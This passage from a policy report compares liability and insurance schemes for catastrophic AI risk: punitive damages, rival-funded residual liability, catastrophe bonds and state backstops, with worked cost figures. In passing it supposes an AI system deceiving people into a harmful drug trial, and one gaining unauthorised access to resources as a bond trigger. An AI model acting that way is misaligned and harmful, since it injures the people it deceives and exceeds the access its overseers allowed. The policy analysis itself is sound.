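### Insurance joined to punitive damages

Gabriel Weil also wants to charge developers for near misses, but through the courts. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives the example of an AI system that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial, where a hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury decides that releasing such a deceptive system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each victim would receive a hundredth of that, $20 million, on top of the $100,000.

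The formula in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives each plaintiff

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate. C_P is the plaintiff's loss, and C_T is the total expected loss from accidents small enough to compensate. E_P measures how much the precautions that prevent this plaintiff's kind of accident also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average across all the small accidents. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion and C_P/C_T is 1/100, so if E_P/E_A is 1, the award is $20 million. If preventing this kind of deception reduces the catastrophic risk only half as much as average, the award falls to $10 million.

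The last term, E_P, responds to a worry that companies would eliminate the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and leave the large danger alone. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen, so he says the formula should give E_P a lot of weight. But nobody has a reliable way to measure E_P. He suggests that testers estimate, for each route to a catastrophe, whether the model could take that route and how likely it would be to do so. He calls the total a lower bound, since testers will miss some routes.

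Punitive damages come only after an accident, which an overconfident founder won't expect. Weil would therefore also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities. A developer could not deploy a model unless it could afford a policy or persuade investors to put up enough money for it to cover itself. Unlike Trout, Weil would let a rich company insure itself.

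Someone must decide which harms count as too large to insure. Weil told Daniel Filan that policies seem to stop at about $10 billion, though his own paper had used $1 trillion (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). He would start with a low figure and let companies prove it too low. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of losses above $100 billion. This gives developers a reason to seek more cover, a reason that Shavell's judgment-proof firm lacks.

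Punitive damages could do far more for safety than a $2 billion policy. In the previous section's calculation, they made the $400 million safeguard worth about $510 million a year to the developer. But they depend on small accidents happening first and on courts being able to make very large awards. The drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, while the Supreme Court usually allows at most about nine times. Several US states also forbid insurers to pay punitive damages, so their legislatures would have to change that rule before premiums there could reflect them.

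Weil and Trout disagree about whether nuclear liability is a good model for AI. Weil thinks a liability limit is tolerable for reactors because regulators know how to make them safe, whereas no one knows how to do that for AI systems of any capability. He wants developers and their insurers to bear the risk of the largest losses. He says the nuclear scheme suits a government that mainly cares about compensation.

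### Rivals who pay what a bankrupt developer cannot

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a frontier AI developer goes bankrupt, the other frontier developers pay whatever it cannot. Benjamin Gil Friedman, then a law student, based the idea on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the customers of one that has failed. A formula would set each developer's share according to its risk, and might include its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

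Developers would then have a strong reason to care about each other's safety. In the $500 billion example, the developer loses its $50 billion and four rivals owe the other $450 billion. Halving the yearly risk would save the rivals an expected $450 million a year in total, so they would gain even if they paid for the developer's $400 million safeguard. None of the private insurance designs gives anyone such a strong incentive.

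The arrangement works only if the rivals can pay $112.5 billion each. Alphabet might manage that over several years, but a smaller developer would go bankrupt too, leaving the others to pay more. Legislators would probably cap the rivals' payments to stop one disaster from destroying the industry. If the cap were $30 billion in total, the safeguard would be worth only $30 million a year to the rivals, and they would no longer pay for it.

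Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices, sharing tools and forming mutuals. He points out in Oxford Law Blogs (2025) that many of the largest US law firms already insure one another, though they compete fiercely. He thinks the cleanest way to limit moral hazard is to make rivals pay only once the developer at fault has nothing left to pay with.

He has doubts about waiting for bankruptcy, though, because the failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less careful buyer might acquire its staff and models. The law could instead require rivals to contribute once damages pass a fixed sum, and treat their payments as loans to the developer.

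The formula for sharing the cost is a weak point because computing power and revenue measure how much a company does, not how carefully it does it. A developer that doubled its safety staff would owe the same share as before, while one that trained smaller models would owe less.

### Catastrophe bonds

Rivals may not have the money when victims need it. Catastrophe bonds avoid this because investors pay in advance. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how a developer could set up a separate company to sell the bonds and keep the money in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a yearly fee, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes to pay claims.

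They estimate the coupon from bonds that cover natural disasters. Investors in those bonds usually want the expected loss plus a few times that amount for taking the risk. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a multiple of four to six, so the coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money raised.

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support about $350–500 million of cover. One estimate is that the market could reach $3–5 billion within years if governments required such cover or investors gained confidence. Even $5 billion is only 1% of the losses from a $500 billion disaster.

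A surcharge would depend on each developer's score on an independent safety index. The coupon is a multiple of the expected loss, which strengthens the incentive to improve safety. If a safeguard cut the expected loss by one percentage point and investors believed it had done so, the coupon would fall by five to seven points. No such safety index exists yet, although several organisations already test models for some of the dangers it would cover.

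It also matters which event makes the bond pay. A bond that pays when a court awards damages would be accurate but slow. One that pays when something measurable happens, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a certain amount of resources, would be fast but might pay for a harmless event or fail to pay for a disaster. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when the measurable event happens and releasing it once a court confirms liability. A third type would pay when AI losses across the industry passed a threshold, but then one developer's carelessness would cost every developer money.

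Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger is greater than developers or regulators assume. It might equally mean that investors didn't understand the product, or didn't want to lose money on it at the same time as an AI disaster lowered the value of their technology shares. Trout and colleagues note that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, and that someone still has to assess the risk before investors will buy.

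### The state as insurer of last resort

Private money can't cover the worst losses. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure developers and charge each a compulsory fee based on its risk. The fee would matter even if the government could never pay the claim, because its main purpose is to make developers more careful.

The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers it insures. To encourage honest answers, Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. Answers that are more common than the group predicted earn a reward. In theory, people earn the most by answering truthfully. But if the state covered $395 billion of the $500 billion loss, each 0.1 percentage point added to the estimated risk would raise the developer's fee by $395 million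 a year. Its employees' incentive to give a low estimate would then far outweigh the survey's reward.

A fee could apply to extinction, which no other form of insurance can cover. If each death is valued at the US government's figure of $13.7 million, the deaths of everyone alive would total about $112 quadrillion. A developer with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing extinction would then owe $112 billion a year. Few companies could pay that, so the fee would effectively ban any model with a risk that high.

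Gregory Allen, in a report for CSIS, wants the state to pay only after the industry has. He cites a sketch by Trout and colleagues in which private insurance covers roughly the first $500 million of losses and an industry-funded pool covers the next few tens of billions. The federal government would be the backstop, much as Congress is for nuclear power. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes licensed AI auditors, sponsored Allen's report.

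Allen mainly wants to help businesses keep using AI after insurers withdraw. He wants Congress to prepare the backstop but wait for better data on AI incidents before setting its terms. The law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think fears about AI's insurability will prove exaggerated, because existing policies pay some claims and a specialist market will grow. Allen replies that if they are right, the backstop will never pay out and will cost nothing. But a backstop that never pays out can still do harm if it makes companies or their lenders less careful.

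Allen also wants Congress to define in advance which kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and which official certifies them. He cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, because the insurers called the attack an act of war. The two sides settled in January 2024, the day before the case reached New Jersey's highest court. A definition based on model failure could lead to similar disputes. If someone uses a model to make a weapon, a lawyer could argue that the model didn't fail because it did what its user asked.

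### A $500 billion loss under a combined scheme

A legislature could combine these designs. In the table below, the developer from the running example has $15 billion of insurance and $10 billion of catastrophe bonds, and four rivals must contribute up to $30 billion between them. The amounts are invented and fairly generous; the bonds, for instance, are twice as large as the whole market that Reti and Weil hope for. The last column shows how much each source's expected annual payment would fall if the developer bought the $400 million safeguard.

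| Source of money | Amount | When it pays | Yearly saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | $15 billion | After a settlement or judgment | $15 million |
| Catastrophe bonds | $10 billion | After the defined event, and perhaps a court ruling | $10 million |
| The developer's own assets | $50 billion | During bankruptcy | $50 million |
| Four rivals | $30 billion | Once the developer's money runs out | $30 million |
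| Victims or the state | $395 billion | Over decades, or never | $395 million |

The scheme pays 21% of the loss, about twice as much as the developer could pay alone. If the loss were 36,500 deaths, each victim's family would receive about $2.9 million of the $13.7 million owed.

The financial incentive to install the safeguard is also too small. If premiums and coupons follow the risk exactly, the safeguard saves the developer $75 million a year, and the developer's rivals would pay up to $30 million to have it installed. The combined $105 million is less than the safeguard's $400 million cost.

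If the state covers the remaining $395 billion for free, the developer's decision stays the same and taxpayers bear the loss instead of the victims. If the state charges a fee that matches the risk, the safeguard saves the developer $470 million a year, so the developer buys it. But even with the safeguard, the developer would owe the state $395 million a year for a model that earns it $300 million, so it would not release the model unless it received a subsidy for the model's wider benefits.

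The private part of the scheme does much better at paying for shared research. Suppose all five developers face this risk, and a one-off $400 million project would halve it for each of them. The project would save their insurers, investors, owners and rivals a combined $525 million a year, paying for itself in about nine months. An uninsured developer working alone would need eight years to recover the cost. A mutual that could collect the money from every member would be well placed to run such a project.

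### Objections and replies

Critics such as Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell how much more dangerous one developer is than another. Trout replies that a government agency would have the same trouble, and that an insurer can still refuse cover until a developer takes a specific precaution. The insurer can also base premiums on the scale of the business, so companies would at least pay more as they deploy more widely. Weil adds that any policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of the danger, even if nobody writes it down.

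Trout also cites the record of cyber insurance. Two worldwide attacks in 2017 led to large insured losses, about $60 million from WannaCry and $3 billion from NotPetya, yet cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims that year. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Merck's $1.4 billion claim, nearly half of the NotPetya total, was on its property insurance, and property insurers had not priced that risk.

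Carpenter proposes an exercise in which insurers would estimate their losses from an imagined AI disaster. This would help them judge how much such a disaster might cost, but they would still have to guess how likely one is.

An insurer may also accept paperwork in place of safety improvements. Critics have found insurers that encouraged customers to complete checklists to avoid liability, or to hide information. Trout thinks a specialist with a monopoly would behave better. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells only nuclear cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. He also cites evidence, including a study of Swiss housing insurance, that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. But nuclear engineers already know what a well-run reactor looks like, whereas an AI insurer's staff would have to work out the equivalent for AI while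 carrying out inspections.

Compulsory insurance could give politicians an excuse not to regulate, and leave the government without experts of its own. Trout acknowledges this risk but notes that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby for a law requiring it, as they did with airbags. Weil would add a clause to any safety law stating that its rules do not replace liability, so that the law and liability could work together.

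The public can't vote out an insurer, and no design for a mutual gives outsiders a say in which risks it covers. An article in Lawfare proposes a body more like FINRA, through which US stockbrokers regulate themselves under rules the government must approve. A mutual could operate under the same kind of government supervision. Most major developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates some of their work on risk, but it has no legal powers and membership is voluntary.

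Rival developers that meet to discuss safety could also fix prices or shut out newcomers. A mutual owned by the five largest developers could refuse to insure a sixth, which could not operate if insurance were compulsory. Friedman would include an exemption from competition law in the statute to protect safety agreements, but this makes such abuse easier unless a regulator can overrule the mutual. Developers already cooperate on safety without any insurance scheme. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

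Developers might move abroad to escape the cost of compulsory insurance. Weil concedes that liability alone can't prevent this, and doubts that the United States and China would agree to enforce each other's court judgments. A country could require insurance from anyone who sells a model there, just as the EU's AI Act already applies its safety duties to those who sell in the EU. Companies would have to give up a large market to avoid the premium. The rule would not protect anyone from a foreign model that its developer offers as a free download.

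State cover could also subsidise risk-taking. Trout and colleagues describe the US terrorism scheme as a straight subsidy and cite evidence of moral hazard. In the combined scheme above, free state cover would be worth $790 million a year without the safeguard. Victims receive that subsidy, since the developer could not have paid them, but the developer also benefits if voters and lenders worry less about its models. Trout and colleagues reply that governments already pay after disasters, whatever they say beforehand. A formal promise lets the state ask for premiums, better security or more openness in return.

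### What anyone has tested or enacted

Nobody has tried any of these designs on a frontier developer, and the analysis behind them is limited. Trout's mandate has the most support, from his model of when insurers reduce harm and many examples from other industries, but he hasn't simulated the mandate. No court has used Weil's formula. Reti and Weil's figures are a rough calculation based on natural-disaster bonds, and Friedman relies on comparisons with banks, insurers and law firms. Allen says the exact amounts in his backstop matter less than the order in which people pay.

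Small experiments in related areas may provide some evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company insures only AI agents that pass its own tests, with outside evaluations every three months. Its coverage limits are far below the losses a catastrophe would cause. Connecticut will license up to five independent organisations to verify AI systems in a voluntary pilot from July 2027. A company that passes can use the result as evidence in court, and the University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot. The pilot doesn't involve insurance, but it could show whether private inspectors can judge AI systems well enough for an insurer to rely on them.

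China has gone furthest with state support. According to CSIS, it is building a national reserve for AI risks with state-controlled insurers and provincial pilots. The purpose is to get more companies to use AI, and CSIS does not describe the effort as a way to make developers more careful.

No legislature seems to have passed or voted down a bill requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. In a 2025 draft report, a group of experts convened by California suggested encouraging insurance. Weil and Arnold criticised the draft for neglecting liability. SB 53, which California enacted that September, does not require insurance. The frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois require audits but not insurance.

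The European Parliament came closest to requiring insurance for AI. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission to propose compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with compensation for deaths and injuries capped at €2 million. The Commission's 2022 proposal on AI liability left compulsory insurance for a later review, which never took place because the Commission abandoned the proposal.
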